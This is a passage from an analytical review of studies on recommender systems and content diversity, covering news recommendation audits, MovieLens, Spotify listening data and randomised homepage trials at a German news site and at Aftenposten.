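The simulations don't include editors, but researchers can compare an editor with an algorithm by giving both the same articles and seeing what each would show a reader. Some researchers calculate the lists of articles themselves from a newspaper's data. Others collect lists from a live service, using people or accounts with different histories. Both methods measure what readers are shown, whether or not they open it.

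### The recommendation box at *de Volkskrant*

Möller and colleagues studied the box of suggestions that the Dutch broadsheet *de Volkskrant* showed beside each article on its website. For 1,000 articles from one week in September 2016, they calculated which three suggestions each of six rules would have chosen from a pool of 21,973 articles. They also had the editors' choices.

One rule chose popular articles. Another chose articles similar in content to the one on the page, and a third, a simple collaborative filter, chose what other readers of that article had read. Two more rules applied content-based and collaborative filtering to a reader's whole history, using the records of 500 randomly selected users. The last rule picked articles at random.

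The researchers mapped the 50 topics of their statistical model, with related topics close together, and measured the topic distance between two articles as the distance between their main topics. They compared newspaper sections and editors' tags in a similar way, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related uses. They also compared tone (how positive and how subjective the wording was) and how close each article's vocabulary was to the Dutch word for politics.

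Two other measures describe the spread of recommendations across the newspaper's sections. Shannon entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of recommendations in section $i$. It rises as the shares become more even. Rao's quadratic entropy, a measure from ecology, is $\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j d_{ij}$, the expected distance between two items drawn at random. Möller and colleagues also calculated a version of each that gives rare sections more weight. In the table, higher numbers mean more variety.

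| Rule | Topic distance | Section distance | Tag distance | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative, whole history | 116.0 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Random | 114.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Content-based, whole history | 96.2 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Popularity | 95.6 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Content-based, current article | 94.4 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Editors | 91.3 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
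| Collaborative, current article | 90.0 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Most differences between the rules were small. The top and bottom rules differed by 26 in average topic distance, while the standard deviation within each rule was between 55 and 68, so suggestions from the same rule varied far more than the rules' averages did. The rules hardly differed in tone or political content. Every rule, including random choice, scored 0.79 or 0.80 for distance from politics, so that measure may be too coarse to detect a difference. None of the measures covered opinions.

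The clearest result was that collaborative filtering produced the lowest topic distance when it used only the current article and the highest when it used everything a person had read. People who open one story about pensions often open another, so a filter that looks only at that story's readers stays close to the subject. A filter that matches people on their whole histories can draw on any interest they share, so its suggestions may have nothing to do with pensions. Using the same histories raised the content-based filter's topic distance only slightly, from 94.4 to 96.2, which suggests that the variety came from other readers' choices.

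This result is partly due to measuring distance from the current article, because any rule that ignores that article will score well, as random choice did. If someone who reads about politics and football sees a football story beside a political one, the topic distance is large, but the story's topic is not new to them. The researchers did not report how far the suggestions lay from each person's past reading. However, the entropy figures do not depend on the current article, and the filter with full histories also came first on three of the four entropy measures. Popularity ranking was very slightly ahead on the fourth, the standard version of Rao's measure.

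The algorithms broadly matched the editors, but that is a fairly weak test. The editors were choosing related articles for a box and mostly stayed within the same section, whereas a front page has to cover the day's news. Möller and colleagues also concluded that ordinary recommenders at least preserve the variety of the articles on offer. Compared with random choice, however, only collaborative filtering with full histories did so for topics. The other four algorithms and the editors had topic distances 16% to 21% lower than random choice.

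The popularity rule had a section distance of exactly zero, so everything it suggested came from the same section as the article on the page. A single site-wide list couldn't do that, so the rule probably ranked articles within each section. If so, the study did not test a plain popularity ranking.

### Past listening and recommended songs

Godinot and Tarissan (2023), in *Measuring the effect of collaborative filtering on the diversity of users' attention*, compared recommendations with people's own past choices, a comparison missing from the Dutch data. They used the play counts of 100,000 people on a music service and the 1,000 most popular tags that Last.fm listeners had attached to songs. They trained a matrix factorisation system on the play counts and had it recommend songs each person had not yet played.

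They measured the spread of tags with a family of formulas:

$$D_\alpha = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a person's listening that falls on tag $i$. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula counts the tags, which the researchers call variety. With $\alpha = 2$, it equals 1 divided by the HHI. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which they call balance. Someone who spends 90% of their listening on rock and 2.5% on each of four other genres has a variety of 5 but a balance of 1.1.

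The variety of a person's past listening was not strongly related to the variety of their recommendations. Most recommendation lists were more varied than the person's past listening, especially in the number of tags, but lists for people with very broad tastes were often less varied.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if people listened to the recommendations. They assumed that each person would play as much recommended music as they had already played in total, with most of the plays going to songs at the top of the list. With only ten recommendations, diversity at $\alpha = 2$ rose for more than 89% of users, but the gains were small on average and went mostly to people who had listened to little music. People whose diversity rose also gained an average of 322 new tags from a list of 50 songs, but that figure exaggerates musical discovery because tags such as "catchy" and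 "favourite songs" count alongside genres.

The effect on each person's diversity depended mostly on how the recommendations fitted their existing habits. Suppose someone listens to 60% hip-hop, 20% rock and 20% soul, a diversity of 2.27 at $\alpha = 2$. They then listen to an equal amount of recommended music, made up of 80% hip-hop, 10% jazz and 10% funk. Their listening now covers five genres instead of three, but hip-hop's share has risen to 70% and diversity has fallen to 1.94. If the system had recommended only jazz, diversity would have risen to 2.78, even though the recommendations themselves had no variety. Godinot and Tarissan found similar real cases, including a hip-hop fan whose mix became less balanced after receiving mainly hip-hop, and a progressive metal fan whose mix became more balanced after receiving other kinds of metal.

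Increasing the number of latent factors, the learned numbers that describe each user and song, made the system better at predicting what people played but generally made its lists less diverse. This is probably because more factors let the system pick out narrow niches rather than only broad tastes. The researchers are inconsistent about the exceptions. They first describe variety as an exception to the decline, then say that variety does trade off against accuracy and that the trade-off disappears once balance is taken into account.

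Godinot and Tarissan's 2021 preprint of the same study used 3,000 latent factors instead of 512, and only 61% of users gained diversity from ten recommendations. The two versions also differed in the penalty that keeps the learned numbers small, so the number of factors may not explain the whole gap. In both versions, the researchers chose the settings that made predictions most accurate, as an engineer would, yet the different settings changed the result for more than a quarter of users.

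These figures describe individuals only, because Godinot and Tarissan did not measure overlap between listeners.

### Google News for different people

Audits of Google News test whether it offers different people the same stories. In *Burst of the Filter Bubble*, Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) studied the German edition. They could not inspect Google's algorithm, so they varied the information it had about a user and compared the news it returned. In one experiment they stated the user's interests, and in another they let Google infer them from behaviour. Only the inferred interests affected the variety of content, and the effect was small. However, Google favoured Focus Online and Die Welt, while more popular sites such as Bild.de appeared less often than their readership would suggest.

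For *What Kind of News Gatekeepers Do We Want Machines to Be*, Nechushtai and Lewis (2018) asked 168 participants from six states to search Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump shortly before the 2016 US election. Participants searched while logged in to their own accounts and reported the first five stories for each candidate. About 41% called themselves liberal and 26% conservative, and Google News showed both groups almost identical sources.

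The recommendations were also highly concentrated. Nieman Lab's *Does your Google News change based on whether you're conservative or liberal* (2018) reports that 14 outlets accounted for 79% of the 1,653 links. The five most prominent outlets overall, led by *The New York Times* and CNN, supplied 49%. Within a single search, the top five supplied an average of 69%, a higher share because different outlets led in different searches.

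Evans, Jackson and Murphy (2022), in *Google News and Machine Gatekeepers*, repeated the exercise with 78 people in Britain in March 2019 and also read the 192 articles that Google recommended. Nine outlets supplied 75% of the links in searches for the two main party leaders, and *Guardian* readers received no more *Guardian* stories than anyone else. Individual lists did differ. For "Theresa May", on average, 3.2 of a person's five stories were not among the five most common, but these differences were unrelated to age, education or politics.

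The British study found two exceptions. Right-wing participants had more personalised results for the left-wing leader Jeremy Corbyn, and they were more likely to see articles unfavourable to immigration. Both correlations were weak (0.29 and −0.23), and the researchers tested more than a dozen, so one or two could easily have arisen by chance. The immigration result still matters for study design, because comparing only outlets would have missed it.

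*More of the Same* (Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis, 2023) describes a much larger audit, run in May 2019 with 1,598 Americans on Google Search, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. It classed results as highly homogeneous if three of the four most frequent sources were the same in every political group. All five platforms met that standard for all four search terms. When people searched Google News for "immigration", for example, *The New York Times* appeared for 94% of liberals and 85% of conservatives. But this test could miss differences between people within a group. Fox News, which had hardly appeared in the 2016 audit, came up nearly as often as *The New York Times* across the platforms in 2019, so an audit's results can go out of date quickly.

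*No Filter Bubbles* (2022) directly compares news aggregators with edited newspaper websites. Personalisation changed the diversity of the aggregators' articles by an estimated 8% to 12%, but the aggregators differed from the newspaper websites by less than 5%.

The audits of search results probably understate personalisation on Google as a whole. People who search for the same politician's name are asking for the same thing, which leaves less room for their histories to affect the results. Google says a person's interests may influence what appears in the "For You" tab of Google News and in Discover, a feed of suggested articles that appears without a search. According to figures in PPC Land's *Google Discover gives 54 publishers exclusive profile controls in secret pilot*, Discover now supplies about two-thirds of Google's traffic to news organisations. The audits also don't isolate collaborative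 filtering, since Google lists relevance, prominence and freshness among the factors in its news ranking.

More recent audits have moved beyond search. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compares Google News with lists from the language models GPT-4o-Mini, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. The models, which newer versions have since replaced, spread attention across outlets less evenly than Google News did. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used automated browsers to visit YouTube's French news section 180 times a day in the twelve weeks before the 2022 presidential vote. Each browser started with no history, so the results show what YouTube offers a newcomer but not what it would offer the same person after months of viewing.

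### From a list to a habit

Even complete lists would not show what people read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service based on its internal records, warns that the logs do not capture everything people saw and that clicks are an incomplete measure of attention. Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble* describes a study of Google Search in which users with different politics saw polarising sites about equally often, but their political outlook largely determined whether they engaged with them.

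A list calculated once also has no feedback loop. Möller and colleagues give the example of someone who first uses a recommender during a football World Cup and reads nothing but sport. If the system then offers only sport, it will never collect data showing that this person cares more about economics. They also noticed that the rarer kinds of article were under-represented in the recommendations, and they expected their share to shrink further if readers' choices fed back into the system. They proposed testing this by running the algorithms on a working site for several months, which is closer to what later trials on newspaper sites have done.

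## What happened to users who followed recommendations

Records from a working service cover what people watched or played while the recommender was learning from their choices, so they include the feedback loop. Researchers have used these records to compare people who followed recommendations with people who didn't, and the same people before and after recommendations began. But users decided for themselves whether to follow the recommendations, and that decision may be connected to how varied their choices would have been anyway.

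### Ratings on MovieLens

Aridor and colleagues used their simulation to try to explain a result from MovieLens, a film site that uses collaborative filtering. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui, Harper and colleagues tracked individual members' rating histories. They believed they were the first to measure the filter bubble by the content of what each person consumed.

Nguyen and colleagues first needed a measure of how different two films are. The usual method compared films' ratings, which shows whether the same people liked them but gives little information about their content. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the "tag genome", which scores each film on descriptive tags, as Noordeh and colleagues later did. Suppose there were only three tags, "war", "funny" and "sad", with scores from 0 to 1. One war film scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, another scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, and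 a comedy scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The straight-line distance between the war films is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.17. The comedy is 1.14 from the first war film and 0.99 from the second. For a viewer who watched all three, the average distance between pairs is 0.77. It would drop to about 0.17 if the viewer replaced the comedy with a third war film much like the others.

GroupLens (2014), the research laboratory behind MovieLens, describes in a post on its website how the researchers prepared the rating histories. They dropped each member's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens chooses those films to learn a newcomer's tastes. They also dropped the next three months of ratings, because new members often rate films they saw years before joining, and because the member and the system need time to adjust to each other. The researchers then divided the remaining ratings into blocks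 of ten consecutive ratings and dropped any left over. The length of observation therefore depended on how many films each member went on to rate.

For each member, the researchers calculated the percentage of blocks in which that person had taken recommendations. They plotted these percentages from highest to lowest and saw natural breaks at 50% and 0%. The "following group" took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the "ignoring group" never took any. The researchers excluded everyone in between from the comparison. The threshold for the following group is lower than its name suggests. If one recommended film is enough for a block to count, someone could qualify by taking one film in every twenty from the system.

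The researchers compared each group's average diversity at the beginning and end of its members' histories, and compared the two groups at both points. The recommendations became slightly narrower over time. The films that members rated also became more alike in both groups, but less so for members who followed recommendations than for those who ignored them. Followers also gave their films higher ratings.

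GroupLens concluded that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that recommenders can help people maintain more variety than they otherwise would. The first claim is plausible, since a new member might start with well-known films of every kind and later work through a favourite genre. But the users who ignored recommendations still used MovieLens to rate films, so their behaviour does not show what people do without a recommender.

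### One study, two reputations

Later researchers cite this study as evidence both for and against the claim that recommenders narrow people's choices. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, cite it for the claim that collaborative filtering reduces content diversity over time. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites it for the tendency of recommenders to "pigeonhole" people into items like those they already chose. Aridor and colleagues instead start from the finding that people's choices narrow even without recommendations.

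Both sides have real results, but they use different baselines. Comparing users with their own past shows that the recommendations, and what followers consumed, became less varied over time. Comparing followers with users who ignored the recommendations shows that followers lost less variety. Only the second comparison gives evidence of the recommender's effect, because a decline that also occurs among people who ignore the system can't be attributed to following it.

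Both sides sometimes overstate the evidence. The GroupLens post was headlined "Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity", although users who followed recommendations consumed a less varied selection than before. Xie and Qi's sentence leaves out the users who ignored recommendations, which makes the decline look like an effect of the algorithm.

The sources also mix up exposure and consumption. In the 2014 abstract and the GroupLens post, the followers' advantage is in the variety of films they consumed. The abstract of Nguyen's dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), instead says that people who took recommendations received more varied ones than people who didn't. These results can both be true, but the second may have arisen because some members took recommendations that happened to be varied and interesting, in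 which case variety led to following.

Xie and Qi interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 complained of repetitive content, and some said they saw it in almost every session. This is good evidence that people notice repetition, but it doesn't show whether they would have found a wider mix by searching. Several said they had opened the search box and couldn't think what to type.

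### Music software and what people have in common

The MovieLens study looked at variety within one person's choices. *Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder, Lee and Buja, 2014) looked at overlap between people, using records of real people who used recommendation software with iTunes, Apple's music program. Its title recalls the worry that Resnick and colleagues raised in 1994. Two of the four researchers had earlier written the shop simulation in which recommendations concentrated sales.

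Researchers compared how much music users had in common before and after they began to receive recommendations, then compared that change with the change among similar users who received none. In this method, called matching, researchers pair each person who got recommendations with someone whose earlier behaviour was much the same, and use the second person's later behaviour to estimate what would have happened without recommendations. If pairs of recommendation users went from one shared artist to eight, and matched pairs went from one to two over the same months, the researchers would credit recommendations with six of the seven extra artists.

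People who got recommendations came to have more music in common, which Hosanagar and colleagues attributed to two effects. One was a volume effect: people consumed more music, which made any two of them more likely to share some of it. The other was a product-mix effect: people chose a more similar mix even at the same volume.

A made-up example shows how the two effects add up. Two people each listen to 10 artists, picked at random from 100. Each of the first person's artists has a 10% chance of being among the second person's, so on average they share one. If both listen to 20 artists, the chance rises to 20% and they share four on average. This is the volume effect, and it occurs even if the recommender doesn't steer them towards the same artists. If the recommender also draws both people towards the same 50 artists, the chance rises to 40% and they share eight on average.

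| Situation | Artists each person hears | Artists they pick from | Average number in common | Jaccard index (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| More listening | 20 | 100 | 4 | 0.11 |
| More listening and a more similar mix | 20 | 50 | 8 | 0.25 |

The Jaccard index still doubles when only the volume of listening changes, so a researcher who sees it rise can't tell whether people's tastes have been pulled together or everyone is just listening more. The two effects also affect variety differently. In the second row, each person has a wider range and nobody's choices have been steered. In the third row, each person's range is just as wide, but half the artists have lost their audience.

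Hosanagar and colleagues welcomed the increase in overlap because they were testing the fear that personalisation would break the public into groups with nothing in common. They concluded that recommendations helped people widen their interests and so gave them more common ground. Someone worried about homogenisation could take the same increase as confirmation. *Measuring online social bubbles* cites the study for a "diversifying effect on purchases", which fits the researchers' interpretation but leaves out their central result, that people became more alike.

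There is other evidence that volume matters. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) cites a panel study by Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, which found that people listened to more music, and more varied music, once they used streaming services. That effect comes from having a vast catalogue for a fixed price as well as from any recommender. Anderson and colleagues also contrast two results on the diversity of attention across a whole platform. Fleder and Hosanagar found that recommendations reduce the diversity of sales, while a 2010 study by Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao found that YouTube's recommendations made video views more diverse. Anderson and colleagues present these as examples of observational analyses and randomised experiments, but Fleder and Hosanagar's result came from a model and a simulation.

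### Listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Spotify, had far more data than earlier researchers. Their main dataset covers over 100 million people who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. They studied only paying subscribers, because the free version limits what people can choose.

To measure variety, they used a map of songs. Spotify trains it on more than 850 million playlists, mostly put together by users, with a method that language researchers developed for words. Songs that people often place in the same playlists end up close together, and each song's position is a list of 40 numbers. The researchers averaged the positions of everything a person played, counting each play, and then measured how closely each song pointed in the same direction as that average. This is the generalist-specialist score:

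$$\text{GS} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu)$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of times the person played song $j$, $s_j$ is the song's position and $\mu$ is the average position. The cosine is 1 for two positions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so a high score means the person listens to a narrow range of music. If every position has the same length, someone who divides their plays evenly between two unrelated styles scores 0.71, and someone who divides them evenly among four scores 0.5. Scores among the most active listeners centred on about 0.5.

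Unlike the HHI, this score distinguishes someone who plays two Beatles songs from someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant. The researchers checked it against simpler measures, and it had a correlation of −0.77 with the entropy of a person's genres and −0.60 with the Gini coefficient. Entropy rises with variety, so the first correlation should be negative. The negative correlation with the Gini coefficient is odd, because a high Gini coefficient normally means concentrated listening, as does a high score. The researchers may have reversed the coefficient so that higher values meant more variety.

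They then calculated two scores for each person, one for "organic" and one for "programmed" listening. Organic listening means songs that people searched for or played from collections, including playlists made by other users. Programmed listening covers personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly and radio stations that the software generates from one song, but also the charts and playlists chosen by Spotify's editors. For the vast majority of people, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening.

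Anderson and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Recommenders might push people into a narrower range, or people might use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want to explore. For example, someone who puts on a recommended jazz playlist while cooking has already decided to listen to jazz.

The measure may account for part of the gap. A person who has played only one recommended song scores exactly 1, and people generally score as slightly narrower when they play less. If someone plays fewer recommended songs than chosen ones, the recommended part will tend to look narrower for that reason alone. The map is also based on listeners' playlists, so a recommender that picks songs people often group together will pick songs that are close together on it.

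Narrow recommendations can make a person's overall listening more varied, because each score compares songs only with the average of their own set. Suppose someone divides their own choices equally between jazz and folk, and the recommender plays them only ambient music. If the three styles are unrelated, the organic score is 0.71 and the programmed score is 1, the narrowest possible. If half of all plays are recommended, the overall score is 0.61, so the person's overall listening is more varied than their own choices.

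### The people whose listening became more varied

Anderson and colleagues also followed subscribers from July 2018 to July 2019. Because people who play more songs get slightly higher scores for variety, they ranked each person against others who played about as much. They then compared where plays came from among people whose listening had become more varied and people whose listening had become less varied.

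The people whose listening had become more varied got a larger share of their plays from playlists they had made themselves, and a smaller share from radio, editorial playlists and charts. The researchers conclude that people become more varied by shifting away from recommendations. However, the chart behind this conclusion compares the two groups' plays in July 2019, at the end of the year studied, so it shows that the more varied group relied less on recommendations than the other group did by then, but not that its members had cut back.

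Some of the change over the year was probably also noise. Scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with scores one month later and at 0.56 with scores a year later, so much of the year's change would appear within a single month. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the larger changes and got the same pattern.

The charts and editorial playlists complicate the question further, because everyone can get the same ones and they involve no collaborative filtering. *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of listening histories on a music platform, separates algorithmic from editorial recommendations and sorts listeners into four types by how they use them. The two kinds of recommendation could have opposite effects on the variety of a person's listening, and which way each effect went depended strongly on the type of listener. Combining them into a single category of "programmed" listening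 could hide both effects. The study also compares the listeners with French radio stations, which repeated songs more than the listeners did but often included more songs by less popular artists.

Results on Spotify also differed by age. Compared with listeners aged 18 to 24, those over 45 had less variety in what they chose and more variety in what Spotify played them. The claim that recommendations are narrower than free choice is therefore less true of the older group.

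### Why following is not an experiment

Self-selection, in which people put themselves into the groups that researchers compare, could have produced the whole MovieLens result. Suppose that curious members lose 2% of their variety over their time on the site and settled members lose 6%, whether or not they follow recommendations. Curious people are more willing to try a suggestion, so suppose they make up 80% of the followers and 20% of the ignorers. The followers would then lose 2.8% on average and the ignorers 5.2%. Followers would narrow less, as Nguyen and colleagues found, even though the recommender had no effect.

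Nguyen and colleagues partly guarded against this by measuring both groups at the start as well as the end. This accounts for groups that begin with different amounts of variety, but not for groups that would have changed at different speeds anyway, as in the example.

The matching by Hosanagar and colleagues goes further because it compares people who had behaved alike before the recommendations began, but it can only match them on what the researchers could see. Someone who has just made friends with a group of keen concert-goers may install recommendation software and start listening to more of what others like in the same month. Comparing that person with a matched user who has the same history but no new friends would make the software look responsible for the change. This problem is especially likely to distort the volume effect, since a growing interest in music could lead someone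 both to install the software and to listen more.

Anderson and colleagues compared two kinds of listening by the same person, so lasting differences between people, such as curiosity or musical knowledge, can't explain the gap, though differences between occasions could. The researchers said they did not know whether recommendations caused the lower variety. They were also cautious about why varied listeners were more likely to stay subscribed. Among the least active subscribers, narrow listeners left Spotify within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the average, compared with 5 points above it for varied listeners. Variety might keep people subscribed, or a love of music might lead people both to listen widely and to stay.

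Spotify ran a randomised experiment on 540,000 users of its free version over one week. It ordered the songs in seven playlists, each covering a decade of music, either by popularity, by closeness to the user's taste, or by a model trained to predict which songs people would finish. Compared with ordering by popularity, ordering by taste led listeners with narrow tastes to play 26% more songs and those with varied tastes to play 10% more. The experiment measured plays and skips, so it doesn't show whether anyone's listening became narrower. It does suggest why a company might end up narrowing what people listen to, because a service that judges its rankings by plays gains most by giving familiar songs to people whose range is already small. Spotify later tested the effect on variety in a randomised trial with podcasts.

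Self-selection does not undermine findings that only describe what happened. MovieLens members' choices narrowed over time whether or not they took recommendations, so a study that follows only a recommender's users and finds narrowing has not shown that the recommender caused it. Recommended and programmed listening on Spotify, taken by itself, was less varied than the listening people chose themselves. Matching makes the evidence for a rise in overlap among music users somewhat stronger than a plain comparison of people who followed recommendations with people who ignored them. The claims that recommendations slowed the narrowing on MovieLens, or caused it on Spotify, are much weaker. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Nguyen and colleagues compared different people over time, while Anderson and colleagues mainly compared different listening by the same person.

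### Films and songs are not news

These records also come from services that differ from news sites in ways that matter for variety. A film from 1975 can be recommended as easily as a new one, and a collaborative filter can use decades of ratings, whereas a news site has to recommend new articles every day before it has much data on who reads them (the cold start problem). People also play favourite songs dozens of times, which has no real equivalent in news, and every repeat counts in the Spotify score.

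The supply of news changes with events, while the film catalogue on MovieLens stays much the same from week to week. During an election campaign, a reader's choices may narrow because the newspaper is full of politics. A study of news readers would need to compare each person's reading with the articles available that day.

Narrowing also means something different in entertainment than in news. Someone who discovers after fifty films that they love westerns, and then mostly watches westerns, may be enjoying themselves more, and the MovieLens users who followed recommendations did give their films higher ratings. Tags such as "war" and "funny", or a map of which songs share a playlist, can't show whether people are missing the subjects and opinions Sunstein worried they would miss. Researchers who study political news through web-browsing records therefore have to look at which outlets people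 visit and at those outlets' politics.

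## Randomised trials on newspaper sites

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the recommender, so curious readers can't sort themselves into one group and readers with settled tastes into the other, as they may have done on MovieLens. If the groups read differently, the recommender is the most likely reason. Newspapers seldom publish such trials, and the published ones mostly measure clicks. Trials at a large German news site and the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* also measured variety, with seemingly contradictory results. The German readers' choices became narrower, while clicks at *Aftenposten* spread more evenly across the paper's sections.

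### One slot on a German homepage

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, worked with a German news site that has more than 20 million visitors a month, charges no subscription and is funded mainly by advertising. Its homepage lists about 80 articles in a single column, and an editor normally sets one order for all readers. For over 20 weeks from December 2017, software randomly assigned each homepage visit to either the editor's order or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article and the editor's first three stayed in place. The algorithm could pick only from articles already on the page, and it typically moved one up by ten places.

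The researchers randomised visits, not people, so the same person might get the editor's page in the morning and the algorithm's in the evening. This let them compare the same reader on both pages. It also meant that nobody used the algorithm's page all the time, so the trial can't show what happens when a feedback loop runs without interruption.

Across visits by the same person, the fourth slot got about 4% more clicks with the algorithm than with the editor. The gain depended on how many times the reader had visited before. The editor did better for people with no more than three earlier visits. At 50 visits the algorithm's choice drew 18.5% more clicks, and further visits added little. The algorithm's advantage shrank on days of surprising political news. For sport, the editor did better on days when German athletes won Olympic gold medals.

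To measure variety, Claussen and colleagues calculated two HHIs for each reader, one for visits with the algorithm and one for visits with the editor. Each HHI shows how concentrated that person's clicks were across broad categories such as politics, sport and finance. For the fourth slot, the HHI was about 6% higher with the algorithm, so clicks there were less varied. The increase was larger among people who had read narrowly in the month before the trial.

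The average HHI was about 0.75, so high that most readers had probably clicked on the fourth slot only a few times. The algorithm drew extra clicks from regular readers, which would tend to lower their HHI, so the number of clicks doesn't explain why it rose.

The effect on everything a person read must have been much smaller, because the fourth slot gets only about 3% of the site's clicks. Suppose a reader clicks on 100 articles, 96 of them outside the fourth slot: 48 on politics, 24 on sport and 24 on culture. With the editor's choices, the four clicks on the fourth slot go to politics twice and to sport and culture once each. With the algorithm, all four go to politics. The HHI for the slot rises from 0.375 to 1, but the HHI for all 100 articles rises only from 0.375 to 0.386. The real change in the slot was much smaller than in this example. The trial shows the direction of this algorithm's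 effect, which might be quite large on a homepage with forty such slots.

### A reader's own history or other people's

Claussen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the algorithm's use of each reader's own history, and think that other readers' data had almost no effect on variety. The algorithm uses both. The site's data team based it on a method that Google engineers published in 2010 for Google News, which predicts how likely a reader is to click on each category. If we leave out a correction for how active the reader is, and suppose that the whole readership's interests stay steady, the formula in the paper's appendix comes down to

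$$\text{score}_j = \frac{n_j + G\,q_j}{n + G}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of times the reader has clicked on category $j$, $n$ is the reader's total number of clicks, and $q_j$ is the category's share of everyone's recent clicks. $G$ is a fixed number of imaginary clicks that the system adds to each reader's record and spreads over the categories in proportion to $q_j$.

Suppose $G$ is 10, politics gets 30% of everyone's recent clicks and football gets 10%. A new reader has clicked on football three times and politics twice. Football scores (3 + 1)/15, or 0.27, and politics scores (2 + 3)/15, or 0.33, so the algorithm puts a political article in the slot. After 50 clicks in the same proportions, football scores 31/60, or 0.52, and politics scores 23/60, or 0.38. Football now gets the slot on every visit, as long as the homepage has a football story, although 40% of this reader's clicks are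 on politics. The real system used several hundred finer categories, so its choices were more varied than in this example, but always choosing the top category exaggerates whatever preference a reader starts with.

The narrowing grew with the number of visits, which suggests that personal history caused it. For people with few visits, whose recommendations came almost entirely from the site-wide trend, the algorithm and the editor led to about the same variety. The gap widened as personal data built up, and it kept widening, though more slowly, at high numbers of visits. A programming error in the first week of January 2018 suggests that personal data also affected clicks. For six days the algorithm received no new personal data, and clicks on the fourth slot fell to about 11% below those for the editor's choice.

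Claussen and colleagues say they have shown causally how recommendations lead an individual into a "rabbit hole" by reinforcing preferences over time, but their design does not establish this. The trial randomly assigned visits to the algorithm or the editor, so the difference between the two is a causal effect both for people with many visits and for people with few. But it did not randomise how often people visited. The chart behind the claim compares heavy visitors with light ones over the whole trial, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who open a news site several times a day might follow one football club closely, which would make it easier for an algorithm to narrow their reading at any point.

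Their conclusion about collaborative filtering also depends on how they use the term. They call the algorithm a combination of collaborative filtering and personalisation, and report that the collaborative part had minimal effect on variety. But that part is $q_j$, the clicks of the whole readership, so it is the same for everyone and works like a popularity ranking of categories. The formula doesn't match readers with others like them, so it has no equivalent of Ben recommending the squid article to Ana. The personal part works more like content-based filtering, since it offers people the categories they have already read.

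The trial is therefore good evidence about history-based personalisation but almost none about collaborative filtering in the usual sense. It fits Möller and colleagues' calculations for *de Volkskrant*, in which using a reader's history moved the content-based filter's recommendations hardly any further from the current topic. It also doesn't conflict with Lee and Hosanagar's trial in an online shop, which Claussen and colleagues cite as a contrast. In that trial, collaborative filtering made each customer's choices more varied.

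Claussen and colleagues also examined which readers the algorithm affected most. The algorithm increased politics' share of clicks on the slot, especially in German states where far-right and far-left parties had done well, and less so in states with high turnout. They interpret this as evidence that people with extreme views or little political knowledge narrow their reading more. However, voting figures for a whole state are weak evidence of an individual reader's views or knowledge, and a larger share of politics does not necessarily mean a narrower mix.

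### The journal version

The trial ended in the spring of 2018. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), its entry in the American Economic Association's register of trials, dates from June 2019. It lists clicks as the only primary outcome and mentions the distribution of reading across categories as something to investigate later. Because the trial was registered about a year after it ended, registration couldn't stop the researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the data. The samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain the rise in HHI. The choice to measure HHI for one slot, instead of using some measure of people's whole reading, matters more. In a working paper from the same month, Claussen and colleagues already reported that personalised recommendations reduce the diversity of what people read.

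*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) is the version of the study published in *Management Science*, and its abstract no longer mentions diversity. The paper reports that the algorithm gets more clicks than the editor on average, that the editor does relatively better when personal data are scarce or preferences vary more, and that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%. Its reference list still includes Lee and Hosanagar's retail trial, but not the works on filter bubbles and polarisation that the 2021 version cited. This change of emphasis doesn't make the earlier figures wrong, but the 2021 working paper is the source to cite for the narrowing.

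### A fifth of the score at *Aftenposten*

*Aftenposten* is Norway's leading national newspaper, and its mobile front page is one long list of articles. Editors place the first four articles and three or four others by hand. Software ranks the rest, up to 90% of the page, from a pool the editors have approved. Before the trial, every reader saw the same ranking. Half of an article's score came from its popularity, a quarter from its recency and the news value journalists gave it, and a quarter from how often people clicked on it when it appeared.

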